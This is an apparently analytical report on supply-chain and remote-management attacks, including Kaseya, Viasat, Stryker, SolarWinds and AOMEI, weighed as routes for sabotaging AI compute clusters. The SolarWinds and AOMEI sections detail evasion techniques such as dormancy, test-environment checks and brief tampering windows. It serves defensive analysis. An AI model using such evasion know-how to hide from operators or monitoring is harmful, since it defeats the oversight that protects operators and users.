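A remote-management tool usually consists of a small program called an agent, which runs on every managed machine, and a central server or web console that sends the agents instructions. Security Magazine's *Up to 1500 businesses affected by Kaseya supply chain ransomware attack* (2021) describes one such tool, VSA, made by the Florida company Kaseya. IT staff use it to install updates, manage backups and antivirus software, and fix faults remotely. An agent follows instructions because they come from the right server, regardless of who is using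 the console. Checking the tool's signature does not reveal an intruder at the console, since the tool has not been altered.

The orders take effect within minutes or hours, so the attacker only has to stay hidden until they go out. They go only to machines enrolled in the tool. If an organisation runs the tool only for its own computers, the attacker doesn't need to filter out strangers' machines, which ShadowHammer's attackers had to do. If a contractor runs it for dozens of clients, one console gives access to all of them.

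### Ransomware sent as maintenance

On Friday 2 July 2021, Kaseya began to hear of odd behaviour on computers that its customers managed with VSA, and reports of ransomware soon followed. Kaseya told customers who ran their own VSA servers to switch them off, and shut down the version it hosted itself.

Kaseya's *Incident Overview & Technical Details* explains that the attackers exploited unfixed flaws in VSA to get past the login on customers' servers and run commands there. They then used VSA's standard functions to send ransomware to the managed machines. Kaseya found no evidence that anyone had changed VSA's own code, so this attack, unlike the one on 3CX, did not depend on the vendor's build system.

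Most of the servers belonged to managed service providers, contractors who look after other firms' computers. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont told ZDNET that the ransomware therefore encrypted the machines of organisations that were not Kaseya's customers. He said the attackers sent it as a "Kaseya VSA Agent Hot-fix", so it looked like a routine repair to the agent.

Kaseya already knew about at least one of the flaws. According to Cisco Talos (2021), the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure had reported it and was working with the company on a fix when the attack began. Unless the report leaked, the attackers found the flaw independently, which suggests that finding it did not take a state's resources.

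The best-known victim was Coop, a Swedish supermarket chain. It closed its 800 shops for almost a week, some of them in villages with no other food shop, according to the encyclopedia article *Kaseya VSA ransomware attack*. Coop paid no ransom and rebuilt its systems from scratch. The attack also hit schools in New Zealand and a town in Maryland.

On 21 July, nineteen days after the attack, Kaseya obtained a decryption key that worked for all the victims, but Coop had already reopened by then. Kaseya's *Updates Regarding VSA Security Incident* (2021) attributes the key only to "a third party" and adds that Emsisoft, a security firm, had confirmed that it worked.

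### Sixty customers, 1,500 businesses

Kaseya said the attack hit fewer than 60 of its direct customers and fewer than 1,500 businesses downstream of them. It had more than 36,000 customers, according to Cybersecurity Dive, so the attackers got into fewer than one in 600. Security Affairs quotes the company's estimate that its customers managed 800,000 to a million small businesses, so the attack reached at most about one in 530 of them.

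The share was small partly because Kaseya found no victims among the customers who used its hosted version. The quick shutdown probably helped too, though nobody knows how many more servers the attackers would have taken without it. But Kaseya did not begin restoring the hosted service until 11 July, as CISA's *Kaseya Ransomware Attack* records, so customers the attackers had never touched went nine days without their management tool.

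The security firm Sophos had evidence of more than 70 affected contractors and more than 350 further organisations, according to The Cyber Post. Its contractor count is higher than Kaseya's total for direct customers, possibly because some of those contractors relied on another contractor's VSA server. Neither company explained the difference.

The attackers' own claim to have encrypted more than a million systems is almost certainly a large exaggeration, even with a chain like Coop among the victims. It would mean an average of over 650 systems for each of 1,500 businesses. Kaseya described the typical business its customers served as a dentist's office, a small accounting firm or a restaurant with fewer than 30 employees.

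### What a criminal attack can show about states

Criminals carried out the Kaseya attack. The Record's *Kaseya* identifies them as affiliates of the ransomware gang REvil, which claimed the attack on 4 July and demanded $70 million for a key to unlock every victim's files.

The Kaseya attack is still evidence about what states can do, because a state with a capable intelligence service could presumably do what a criminal gang did. It provides little evidence about whether a state could hit one chosen target, because REvil, like the 3CX attackers, could profit from almost any victim within reach. Locking 1,500 small businesses out of their systems would not stop an AI cluster, and such a conspicuous attack would warn the cluster's operator.

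The damage was also reversible by design, because a ransomware gang needs a working decryption key to sell. A saboteur could use the same route to erase data permanently, perhaps while displaying a ransom demand as NotPetya did. The weeks that some of Kaseya's victims spent recovering are therefore a poor guide to how long recovery from sabotage would take.

### The KA-SAT modems

The attack on Viasat, an American satellite company, is better evidence about states. It took place on 24 February 2022, the day Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The attackers hit KA-SAT, a European satellite broadband network that Viasat had bought the year before. Skylogic, a subsidiary of the satellite operator Eutelsat, still ran the part they hit.

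Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) reports that the attackers got in through a misconfigured VPN device and moved across the network to the section staff used to manage the service. Shortly after 03:00 UTC, modems in Ukraine began flooding the network with traffic, which made it hard for other modems to stay connected. While engineers were dealing with this, the attackers sent genuine management commands to many home modems at once, overwriting key data in the modems' memory. From about 04:15 UTC, modems across much of Europe dropped off the network over some 45 minutes and did not try to reconnect.

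Viasat found no evidence that the attackers had used its normal process for distributing modem software and firmware, or that anyone had interfered with its supply chain. The day after Viasat published its account, researchers at SentinelOne described AcidRain, a modem-wiping program that they connected to the attack. The two accounts are compatible because a management command can start a program as well as change a setting.

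The attack disabled tens of thousands of modems, including most of those active in Ukraine. Viasat counted several thousand affected customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe, so most of the victims were outside Ukraine. German wind turbines that used the service lost their remote monitoring. Viasat calls the commands "targeted", but if the aim was to cut Ukrainian communications, the attackers either could not separate Ukrainian modems from the rest or did not bother to. The network's own divisions limited the collateral damage more than any visible restraint by the attackers. Viasat's government customers and its networks elsewhere in the world were unaffected because they were separate from the part the attackers had entered.

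Viasat did not name an attacker but believed the purpose was to interrupt service. Unnamed US officials blamed Russia's military in a *Washington Post* report of 28 March. *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, an entry in a legal database run by CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre, lists that report as a source. In May the European Union, Britain and the United States formally attributed the attack to Russia. The attack's military effect is harder to establish. The same entry cites a Ukrainian official who told Reuters of a "huge loss in communications" at the start of the war, but this is weak evidence because it is one official's remark, made in the war's third week.

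Viasat stabilised most of its network within hours of the attack and all of it within days, yet five weeks later it was still supplying new modems and had shipped nearly 30,000. A factory reset would have restored the old ones, but some could not be fixed over the air, and Viasat judged that sending replacements was the quickest way to get those customers back online. Much of the delay arose because the modems were scattered across a continent in the homes of people who were not technicians. An AI cluster is in one place with trained staff nearby, so the same kind of damage would probably take less time to repair.

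### One company's devices

In March 2026 attackers used a management tool to wipe devices at Stryker, an American medical equipment maker. Stryker managed its computers and phones with Microsoft Intune, which lets administrators enforce security settings and remotely erase lost devices. *Iran-Backed Hackers Claim Wiper Attack on Medtech Firm Stryker* (Krebs on Security, 2026) cites a source who said the attackers had apparently sent the erase command to every connected device. Stryker sent home more than 5,000 workers in Ireland.

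TechRadar's *Stryker hackers allegedly wiped tens of thousands of devices* gives more detail, citing an unnamed source. The attackers took over one Intune administrator's account, used it to create another with the highest level of rights, and erased almost 80,000 devices within hours. A group calling itself Handala claimed to have erased 200,000. The lower figure is more believable because investigators found no sign of the huge data theft that Handala also claimed.

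Accounts differ on whether the attackers used malware. Tom's Hardware's *Iran hacking group claims attack on med-tech company Stryker* reports that Stryker saw no indication of any, while the U.S. Justice Department's *Justice Department Disrupts Iranian Cyber Enabled Psychological Operations* refers to a "destructive malware attack" on an unnamed medical technology firm. Stryker's version fits better with employees' reports that the company had told them to remove Intune from their phones. The Justice Department stated that Iran's Ministry of Intelligence and Security used Handala's website to claim credit. The security firm Palo Alto Networks had separately linked the group to the ministry.

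The damage stayed almost entirely inside Stryker. The company said that the attack did not affect its medical products or anything beyond its internal Microsoft systems, although it did erase some employees' own phones. This would appeal to a saboteur targeting a single AI cluster, because the operator's console manages only the operator's machines.

The Stryker and Viasat attackers, however, broke into the victim's own management system, or that of the firm running its network, rather than getting in through a vendor. The two attacks are good evidence that a management tool can be used to do rapid, large-scale damage, but not that a state could do the same from inside the company that makes the tool.

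### A support service as a way into the Treasury

In the BeyondTrust case, the attackers did come through a vendor. BeyondTrust, an American company, runs a hosted service that lets support staff take control of a user's computer to fix it. In December 2024, attackers used this service to get into computers at the US Treasury.

The company's investigation, summarised in The Hacker News' *BeyondTrust Zero-Day Breach* (2025), found that the attackers exploited a previously unknown flaw in another company's program to enter one of BeyondTrust's cloud accounts. There they obtained a key that worked on a second account, which ran the support service, and that let them reset passwords on customers' copies of the service. The breach involved 17 customers.

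BeyondTrust noticed unusual activity on one customer's service on 2 December and revoked the key three days later, after finding that several customers were affected (both dates from Cybersecurity Dive). It told the Treasury on 8 December. In a letter to the Senate, the U.S. Treasury (2024) reported that the intruders had remotely entered some staff workstations and read unclassified documents, and attributed the attack to a hacking group sponsored by the Chinese state. Bloomberg reported that one of the computers belonged to Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Sanctions Chinese Hackers for Treasury, Telecom Breaches*.

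This attack shows a state-backed group using a vendor's management service to reach a well-protected government department. The attackers could pick their targets by name because the service kept its customers separate and the vendor knew who they were. They are known only to have read documents. With remote control of workstations they could also have deleted files, but that would have ended their access immediately, and controlling Treasury officials' workstations is far from controlling the servers that run the department's systems. An operator who let a supplier's engineers into a cluster through such a service would take a larger risk.

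### Who can do this now

On 2 November 2026 an unidentified attacker uploaded malicious updates of cPGuard, a security product for Linux web-hosting servers. About 2,950 servers installed them in a little over 70 minutes and ran them with full control of the machine, according to Help Net Security's *Poisoned cPGuard update hits thousands of web hosting servers*. The updates copied passwords and access keys and installed a backdoor.

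The day before, the attacker had opened an account with the vendor, OPSShield, under a false name and installed a free trial to study how the product communicated with the vendor's licensing system. About an hour and a half later, the attacker turned to the billing portal and within minutes could run commands on the server behind it. The false updates appeared roughly ten hours after the first probe, whereas the 3CX attack took sixteen months.

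OPSShield attributes this speed to AI tools, which it says have cut the time needed to find weaknesses, understand unfamiliar software and build attack programs from weeks to hours. It infers this from how fast the attack went, and its investigation does not rule out other explanations. The company still does not know how the attacker obtained the key to its update storage or gained control of the billing server. If the attacker had bought or stolen the key earlier, the ten hours would cover only the last part of the work.

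Evidence from other attacks makes the explanation plausible. Maniath and Jasmin (2026), in *Threat actors use AI-assisted framework to target Linux systems*, report for Microsoft that AI assistance sped up intrusions into Linux servers. Attackers also began exploiting two flaws in AhsayCBS, a program contractors use to manage their clients' backups, three days after the details became public in October 2026. TechRadar's *Hackers turn business backup servers into crypto mines* describes one of their scripts as apparently written by AI. Those attackers only wanted to mine cryptocurrency, but a victim of a mass wipe needs its backups to recover, so a saboteur who reached them first could make the damage last much longer.

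Weak checks by vendors have also lowered the skill required. In August 2026 unknown attackers diverted internet traffic meant for Softaculous, which makes Virtualizor, a control panel that hosting companies use to create and run virtual servers. The attackers falsely claimed a block of internet addresses, and some internet providers sent them its traffic for about 33 hours. According to the Russian magazine Xakep's *BGP-атака позволила распространить вредоносные обновления Virtualizor* (2026), Virtualizor did not check signatures on its updates, so it installed the attackers' fake one. One hosting company found traces on five of the 34 machines it examined. Softaculous thinks that few servers received the update but cannot list them, because their requests went to the attackers and never appeared in its records.

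Other attackers have put more effort into staying hidden. Between April and July 2026, a group that Google has not linked to any country altered files on the servers of AOMEI, a maker of backup software, for five to ten minutes at a time and then restored the originals. Help Net Security's *AOMEI Backupper servers hijacked for minutes at a time to push backdoor* (2026) reports that machines that checked in during those minutes could receive a backdoor and a genuine copy of Radmin, a commercial remote-administration tool. An organisation that already uses such tools could easily overlook another copy. AOMEI's first review found no breach.

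An attacker can also make it harder for the vendor to repair the damage. In January 2026, somebody pushed a malicious update to users of the Indian antivirus product eScan for about two hours. It blocked further updates, so the vendor could not repair those machines automatically and told customers to contact it for a fix, according to The Hacker News' *eScan Antivirus Update Servers Compromised to Deliver Multi-Stage Malware* (2026). The cPGuard attacker left the update channel working, and OPSShield used it to remove the hidden access.

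A state with money could buy access to some networks instead of breaking in itself, provided that someone else had already broken into the right one. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Company Associated with Salt Typhoon* (2025) names Yin Kecheng, a Shanghai hacker affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security, as involved in the Treasury breach. A later Treasury announcement, *Treasury Sanctions China-based Hacker*, added his partner Zhou Shuai, a broker who had sold stolen data and access to compromised networks since at least 2018. The department judged that a list of targets Zhou worked from in 2020 almost certainly came from Chinese intelligence services.

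Small groups can now take over thousands of servers in a day if they don't mind whose servers they are. Sabotaging a particular cluster is a different task, because the attacker has to reach one operator who tests updates, limits remote access and watches its administrators' accounts. None of the fast attacks of 2026 attempted this. AI tools may shorten that work too, but they would also help the defender, and the published cases do not show who gains more.

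The wide spread of these skills also makes deterrence harder. When only a few states could disable thousands of machines, a victim had few suspects, but after a sudden wipe in 2026 it would have to consider criminals, hired hackers and several governments. Governments took about eleven weeks to formally attribute the Viasat attack, even though it coincided with Russia's invasion of Ukraine. A government that sabotaged a rival's AI project as a warning would need the rival to know who was responsible, and might have to claim the attack itself.

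Operators can defend against a false update by waiting to install it. Servers that did not check for updates during the 70 minutes escaped the cPGuard attack, and holding each release for a few days would have protected the others. Waiting does not work against an order from a management console, because the agents carry it out at once. The closest equivalent is to require a second administrator to approve any command sent to many machines, much as Cooper and colleagues recommend for signing software. This might not have protected Stryker, though, if the account its attackers reportedly created had enough rights to turn the requirement off.

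## Detectability: SolarWinds Orion

A state that keeps sabotage in reserve has to stay hidden for far longer than an attacker who gives orders through a management console. The best evidence on whether this is possible is the compromise of SolarWinds, a Texas software company. Attackers were in its network for almost two years, and their code was in its customers' networks for almost nine months, before anyone recognised the attack.

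The attackers distributed the code in updates to Orion, the company's network-monitoring product. CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies, Critical Infrastructure, and Private Sector* explains that administrators commonly give Orion "pervasive privileges", which makes it a valuable target. According to the alert, the US government attributed the attack to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, in April 2021. CISA thought the attackers wanted to collect information.

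### When the attack began

SolarWinds at first dated the attack to September 2019, the month of the earliest suspicious activity reported in its *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* (January 2021). Five months after the attack's discovery, SolarWinds had evidence that the attackers had been using stolen credentials in its systems for at least nine months before October 2019, which moves the start back to January 2019 or earlier.

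The SEC's *Amended Complaint* (2024) also gives January 2019 as the earliest confirmed access. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the US stock market, filed it in a lawsuit against SolarWinds and its head of security, Timothy Brown. It alleges that the attackers came in through the company's VPN from a device the company did not manage, a weakness one of its engineers had reported in June 2018. SolarWinds says it does not know exactly how they got in, but that the most likely routes are an unknown flaw in another company's product, password guessing, or tricking an employee. Both accounts could be true, because the attackers could have guessed the password they used on the VPN or tricked an employee into revealing it.

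The complaint's allegations never went to trial. A court dismissed most of them in July 2024, according to *Key Takeaways for Companies After SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark SolarWinds Enforcement Action* (2025), a note to clients from the law firm Parker Poe. The SEC dropped the rest in November 2025, and its *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) says only that it did so "in the exercise of its discretion".

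The attackers tested their method before using it. Microsoft's *Analyzing Solorigate, the compromised DLL file that started a sophisticated cyberattack* reports that by October 2019 they were adding empty classes (blocks of code that do nothing) to Orion. They had a working tool by 20 February 2020, the build date CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* reports for it. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020), which disclosed the attack, describes a tampered file that SolarWinds signed on 24 March 2020.

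Microsoft's *Deep dive into the Solorigate second-stage activation* (2021) estimates that the attackers began working by hand inside chosen victims' networks in May 2020. They removed their code from SolarWinds on 4 June, according to IT World Canada. On 12 December the security firm FireEye told SolarWinds about the compromise.

The dwell time therefore depends on where one starts counting:

| Starting point | Date | Time until 12 December 2020 |
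|---|---|---|
| Earliest confirmed access to SolarWinds | January 2019 | about 23 months |
| Start in the company's first timeline | September 2019 | about 15 months |
| Test insertion in Orion | October 2019 | about 14 months |
| Build date of the tampering tool | 20 February 2020 | 296 days |
| Signature on a tampered update | 24 March 2020 | 263 days |
| Probable start of work inside chosen victims | May 2020 | about 7 months |
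| Attackers remove their code from SolarWinds | 4 June 2020 | 191 days |

The attackers hid for 23 months from SolarWinds, whose monitoring the SEC called inadequate. Their code went unrecognised for 263 days by thousands of customers, some of them security firms. The 263 days would matter more to a saboteur, since that is roughly how long the code was in place and available for use. The attackers took about 14 months from their first confirmed access to get the code to customers.

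### Hiding from the developers

According to CrowdStrike, SUNSPOT, the tool that swapped an Orion source file during compilation, checked every second whether a compilation had started so that it could make the swap before the compiler read the file.

Much of the tool was designed to avoid build errors, which would have led developers to investigate. It replaced the source file only if the file's hash matched the one the attackers expected. The attackers also suppressed compiler warnings about their code and included a way to stop the tool without interrupting a replacement partway through. CrowdStrike concluded that the attackers understood how SolarWinds built Orion before they wrote the tool. They probably had Orion's source code to learn from, because SolarWinds believes they moved files containing it.

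CrowdStrike's *Stellar Performances* reports that a detection model the firm shipped in September 2019, about five months before the attackers built SUNSPOT, flagged the tool with high confidence. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and CrowdStrike ran the test only after the attack had become public. If the attackers had expected that model on the build server, they could have altered the tool until the model no longer flagged it. Still, the result suggests that ordinary security software on the build server might have forced them to work harder.

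### Hiding from the customers

The code that reached customers, which FireEye named SUNBURST, did nothing for the first 12 to 14 days. A customer who tested each update on a separate machine for a week would have seen Orion behaving normally. Microsoft found that the code then stopped if the name of the machine's network included "test" or "solarwinds", which kept it inactive in many laboratories and at SolarWinds itself. It also stopped if it found tools analysts use to take programs apart, and according to FireEye it tried again later. It disabled some security products.

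The code contacted the attackers only after these checks. Its messages imitated those of the Orion Improvement Program, a genuine part of the product that communicates with SolarWinds, and it stored what it had learned in one of Orion's own settings files. For each victim, the code looked up a different address under the attackers' domain, and part of the address encoded the name of the victim's network. The attackers could therefore identify the victim and choose their reply accordingly. One kind of reply shut the code down permanently, and another directed it to a second server for further instructions.

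The attackers chose a few victims to receive a second stage based on Cobalt Strike, a commercial toolkit for testing network defences. Microsoft found that they took great care to launch it in a way that did not trace back to Orion, so that a victim who discovered the second stage would not be led to the tampered update. They also gave each machine its own version, with different file names and a different server, so that finding one implant gave little help in finding the next. They turned off a machine's event log before work that would leave many entries in it, and turned it back on afterwards.

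The tampered 3CX app triggered security alerts within days of becoming active. One likely reason SUNBURST stayed hidden longer is that it did very little on most of the machines it reached, whereas the 3CX attackers' code went on to download a program that collected browser histories from ordinary office computers. The SolarWinds attackers gave up most of their possible victims to stay hidden.

### From 18,000 downloads to fewer than 100 victims

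SolarWinds initially reported that up to 18,000 customers could have been vulnerable. It later complained that news reports had mistaken this for the number of customers whose systems the attackers had entered. It now puts that number below 100, or at most about one in 180 of the 18,000.

The figure of 18,000 came from download records. Some customers never installed the update they had downloaded, and others installed it on a server with no internet access, where the code could not reach the attackers. Most of the remaining servers looked up the attackers' first domain and went no further. SolarWinds got its lower figure by sampling these look-ups and estimating how many customers' servers had gone on to communicate with the attackers. The company had an interest in a low number, but Microsoft saw the same pattern in its own data, with a "handful" of machines moving on to a second server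 in May and June.

Other counts differ partly because they measure different things. The SEC says SolarWinds delivered compromised products to more than 18,000 customers, which counts every download as a delivery. In January 2021 SecurityWeek reported, as an early impression, that a few hundred customers seemed to have received the second stage. SolarWinds' later estimate is better because it at least has a stated method.

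Government figures for the whole campaign cover more than the Orion compromise. CISA found that the attackers had broken into some victims' networks by guessing passwords or using badly protected administrator accounts, and it was also investigating organisations that did not use Orion. An exact count of all the campaign's victims would therefore be larger than an exact count of those breached through SolarWinds. SolarWinds nevertheless describes its estimate as consistent with those of US government bodies.

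SUNBURST needed commands from outside, so isolating a server defeated it. Code written to cause damage at a set time would still work on an isolated server, but the attacker would be unable to cancel it.

### The warnings that nobody connected

FireEye found the attackers in its own network and traced the intrusion to the malicious code in Orion. The SEC describes an unnamed security firm, almost certainly FireEye, that did this and alerted SolarWinds the same day. The code had therefore gone undiscovered until the attackers used it against a company that specializes in investigating intrusions.

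FireEye advised other organisations to look for similar evidence, which the attackers left while moving around a network. One sign was an account that logged in from two places too far apart to travel between in the time separating the logins. An implant that the attacker never used would leave no such traces.

Two customers had reported suspicious activity involving Orion earlier. According to the SEC, a US government agency suffered an attack involving Orion in May 2020. In July a SolarWinds engineer wrote to Brown that Orion's behaviour on the agency's server had "spooked" him. Brown replied that it was very concerning, and decided that either the attacker had already been in the agency's system or someone was trying to use Orion in a larger attack. SolarWinds says it investigated the first of the two reports with the customer and two outside security companies, but none of them found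 the cause.

The SEC alleges that a security firm reported a similar attack in October and that SolarWinds employees noticed the resemblance. It also alleges that when the firm asked whether the company had seen anything like it before, an employee said no, then told a colleague that this was a lie. SolarWinds dates its second report to November and says it did not recognise the malicious code then either.

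Each customer knew about its own odd incident, but only SolarWinds knew about both. If the SEC's account is right, an honest answer in October might have exposed the attack up to two months sooner. In that case, part of the 263 days was due to the vendor's silence rather than the attackers' skill, and a state planning a similar operation could not count on a vendor staying silent.

### What the other customers had to do

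Customers the attackers had ignored still had a lot of work to do. On 13 December 2020, the day FireEye published its findings, CISA ordered civilian federal agencies to disconnect affected Orion systems. CISA then issued an alert with recovery steps that depended on how far the attackers had gone.

Under CISA's instructions, an organisation that had installed the tampered update could rebuild its Orion server once forensic analysis had shown no further activity and it had changed every password and key that the server had used. It also had to block the server from communicating with the internet and keep its logs for at least 180 days. Organisations with signs of further activity had to assume that the attackers controlled their network, and might have to rebuild all of it. The same applied to any organisation whose calls to the attackers' domain had stopped suddenly before 14 December through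 no action of its own, since the attackers might have moved to a route that was harder to detect.

CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise* records that in January 2021 CISA required federal agencies that had run the affected versions to carry out forensic analysis, and required their departments to report the results.

An AI company that found such code in its cluster management software would face a similar task, even if the attackers had never sent an order. It might have to halt a training run to check the servers and replace their credentials. That delay would set the company back, but it would come when the company found the code, possibly long before the attackers wanted to stop anything.

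The attackers lost thousands of unused implants within three days of FireEye's warning. By 15 December, several companies had arranged for the attackers' domain to point to a Microsoft address that caused the code to shut down. CISA says this ruled out any future use of the implants, although it did not remove the attackers from networks where they had already moved on to the second stage. A state that relied on one vendor's channel to threaten a rival's clusters could lose the whole threat just as quickly.

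Delaying each update by a few days would have protected many cPGuard customers, but Orion customers would have had to wait about 263 days and go without Orion's security fixes in the meantime. CISA recommended installing later Orion updates within 48 hours of release.

### Rebuilding the product to check it

A reproducible build produces the same file, byte for byte, whenever anyone compiles the same source code with the same tools. Ordinary builds often differ for harmless reasons. For example, the compiler may write the build time or a folder name into the file. Once developers have removed such differences, a second team can compile the source on its own machines and compare its file's fingerprint with the vendor's. If the fingerprints differ, something in one of the builds is wrong.

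This check would probably have caught the SolarWinds attack. The source code was clean, so an independent rebuild would have lacked the almost 4,000 lines the attackers had added, and the fingerprints would not have matched. The check might even have exposed the empty classes of October 2019, five months before SolarWinds signed the tampered file that FireEye examined. But somebody would have had to compare the fingerprints before release and stop the release if they didn't match.

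The rebuild also has to take place on machines the intruder does not control. SolarWinds now builds its software in three separate environments with different credentials and compares the results, so an attacker would have to break into all three to go undetected. With three builds, the company can also see which one differs from the others. Its customers cannot repeat the check because they do not have the source code, so they have to trust that SolarWinds does it properly.

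Rebuilding would not catch malicious code in the source, since every build would contain it. An attacker could put it there by taking over a developer's account, or a government could compel the vendor to add it, though version control would keep a record of the change. Rebuilding would also miss a compromised compiler or a tampered outside library if all the builds used the same copy. Nor does it help when attackers misuse the program without changing it, as the Kaseya attackers did.

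### Ten minutes at a time

The SolarWinds attackers left their code in signed files that any customer could later examine. The attackers who hijacked the servers of the backup-software maker AOMEI in 2026 left much less to examine because they restored the original files within ten minutes. Mandiant's *Investigating Ephemeral Supply Chain Tampering* (2026) says its investigators had never before seen a supply-chain compromise with such short windows of tampering.

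The attackers altered settings files that told the backup program which package to download and what to show in pop-up notices. They also supplied a checksum, a number used to confirm that a download is intact, that matched the malicious package, so the package passed the program's own test. Comparing rebuilt copies of the program would have found nothing, because the attackers had not changed it.

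Help Net Security reports that on 28 May a ManageEngine security product recorded the backup program installing a remote-administration tool on two customers' machines in different countries. The product was set to log such events without blocking them, and one customer raised the alarm ten days later, on 7 June. ManageEngine told AOMEI the same day. AOMEI suggested that someone had tampered with the files in transit. ManageEngine thought this implausible because both machines had downloaded the files from AOMEI's servers over encrypted connections and unrelated networks.

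ManageEngine then requested the same files from AOMEI and received only clean ones. It began monitoring the servers continuously and on 16 July caught a malicious version that disappeared within minutes. AOMEI's first review missed the breach. The company found traces in its server logs only after ManageEngine told it the exact time of the tampering, according to Martin and Greig (2026), *AOMEI yet to notify customers after hackers hijacked its software updates*. Google and Mandiant recorded another window of tampering on 20 July.

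If AOMEI inspected a server once a day at a random moment, it would have about a 0.7 per cent chance of inspecting it during a given ten-minute window that day. Hourly inspections would raise the chance to one in six. Unless AOMEI records every change to its files, it will usually see a clean server and conclude that nothing is wrong.

Short windows limit the attackers too. A customer's machine that checks for updates once a day has only a 0.7 per cent chance of checking during a given window. Unless the attackers knew when it checked, they would need about 100 windows for an even chance of reaching it. This seems not to have mattered to the AOMEI attackers, who served malware to almost any machine that requested an update. A state trying to reach one cluster would have to know the cluster's update schedule or repeat the tampering many times, risking exposure each time.

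These precautions did not hide the attack on customers' machines, where the first known traces appeared. Restoring the vendor's files did not remove those traces. The attack lasted five to ten weeks, from the start of the campaign in April until the customer raised the alarm on 7 June. The public and most of AOMEI's customers heard about it only in October, and on 20 October the company said it had not yet identified or notified the infected customers.

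### Counting only the attacks that came to light

Dwell times are known only for operations that someone discovered. Suppose investigators have found 20 supply-chain compromises, which lasted a year on average before discovery. Those 20 could be all the compromises that attackers carried out, or they could be a tenth of 200, with the other 180 still hidden. The average dwell time of the known cases would be a year either way, so it can't be used to estimate how many others there are.

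The list of known cases also makes recent attacks look shorter than they are. A list drawn up in 2026 can include an attack from early that year that lasted two weeks, but not one that will stay hidden for three years. CrowdStrike exposed the 3CX attack 16 days after the tampered app was signed, while the same gap for SolarWinds was 263 days, so that comparison is poor evidence that defenders have improved.

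Even for a known attack, the first estimate of dwell time tends to be too low. During its investigation, SolarWinds moved its estimated start date eight months earlier, and the SEC acknowledges that the attackers may have had access before January 2019. Google researchers quoted by Martin and Greig think AOMEI's attackers probably opened more attack windows than anyone observed.

The known espionage cases may understate how long a dormant sabotage implant could go undetected. FireEye discovered the SolarWinds attack after the attackers had entered its network, and ManageEngine noticed the AOMEI attack when the backup program installed an extra tool. In both cases the attackers had used their access. Defenders have fewer chances to notice code that waits for an order and sends nothing out.

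On the other hand, routine maintenance can remove dormant code. The SolarWinds attackers took theirs out of the build in June 2020, and any customer who installed a later version of Orion would ordinarily have overwritten the tampered file. Operators also replace servers and change software for reasons unrelated to security. An attacker who wants to keep a reserve of dormant code for years has to renew it and occasionally check that it still exists, which creates some of the traffic that dormant code avoids.

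SolarWinds warned in January 2021 that similar tools might already be operating in other companies' build systems. Its search found no trace of SUNBURST in more than 70 of its other products, but such a search can find only the code it is designed to find. Attackers can better judge how well such tools stay hidden, because a government knows how many of its own implants are still in place and how many its rivals have found. It may therefore have good reason to be confident in its concealment, though nobody outside can check.

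## Collateral damage: NotPetya and the M.E.Doc updater

Unlike the SolarWinds attackers, who used their access to spy, the attackers who took over the updates of M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program, used them to spread malicious code that made infected machines unusable. They released this code, called NotPetya, on 27 June 2017, and it disrupted companies in Europe, Asia and the Americas. Several governments hold Russia's military responsible, though the attack also disrupted some Russian companies.

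The tampered updates went only to M.E.Doc's users, and NotPetya then spread from their machines by other means. The attack therefore doesn't prove that sabotage through an update channel can't be contained.

The Ukrainian company Intellect Service makes M.E.Doc, which businesses use to deal with the country's tax systems. Cisco Talos, which examined the vendor's servers after the attack, says 80 per cent of Ukrainian businesses use the program but gives no source for the figure.

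### Three tampered updates

ESET examined all the M.E.Doc updates released in 2017 and found a backdoor in at least three, dated 14 April, 15 May and 22 June. Eleven updates released between those dates were clean. The attackers had built the backdoor into one of the program's legitimate components, and ESET thinks it very unlikely that they could have done this without the source code.

The backdoor ran whenever M.E.Doc checked for a new version. Every two minutes it contacted the vendor's update server for commands, and it hid the data it had collected inside these requests. A company watching for connections to unfamiliar addresses would have seen only M.E.Doc connecting to its vendor's server. The M.E.Doc attackers therefore had no domain of their own for defenders to take over, whereas defenders did take over the SolarWinds attackers' domain.

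The attackers needed control of the vendor's server. Talos found that they had logged in with an administrator's stolen credentials and changed the settings so that update requests passed through to a second machine they controlled. The logs recorded this on 22 June and 27 June. No logs survived for April or May, but Talos thought it reasonable to assume that the attackers had done the same then.

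The backdoor also collected EDRPOU numbers, the codes that identify every organisation doing business in Ukraine. One copy of M.E.Doc can handle several companies' accounts, and the backdoor collected all their codes, along with email passwords. The attackers could therefore tell whose machine they had reached and send commands to that machine alone. ShadowHammer's attackers had to learn their targets' network addresses in advance, but M.E.Doc's customers had already entered the codes that identified them. ESET calls the backdoor a platform for both espionage and sabotage, though it is hard to tell which the attackers intended before June.

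The attackers may have lost most of their access once, even though no defender had noticed them. On 18 May, three days after the second tampered update, they used M.E.Doc to distribute ransomware known as XData, which infected few machines, mostly in Ukraine. ESET hypothesizes that the vendor had surprised them by releasing a clean update on 17 May, and that most users had installed it by the next day. If so, a routine release did more to stop the attack than any security product. The attackers put the backdoor back on 22 June and waited only five days before using it.

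### Three hours on 27 June

On the day of the attack, update requests passed to the attackers' machine from 09:12 to 12:31 UTC. The attackers then restored the server's settings, and somebody erased their machine that evening. Talos found no organisation newly infected outside those hours in its records from customers' computers. Intellect Service at first denied several times that anyone had compromised its server, according to SecurityWeek, but later gave the investigators access.

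Once NotPetya had infected a machine, it tried to infect every other machine it could find on the same network. Gofman, a security researcher at Microsoft, describes how it took passwords from the machine's memory, used them to copy itself to other computers, and started itself there with ordinary administration tools. If that failed, it tried to exploit flaws in Windows that Microsoft had already fixed. Installing the fixes was not enough, because an up-to-date machine would still accept a valid password.

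ESET (2017) reported three days after the attack that NotPetya used its Windows exploit only against local network addresses. WannaCry, a ransomware outbreak that used the same exploit a month earlier, also attacked addresses outside the local network. ESET found that the affected companies outside Ukraine had VPN connections to branches or business partners in Ukraine. These connections joined the offices into one internal network, so NotPetya could spread abroad even though it searched only locally.

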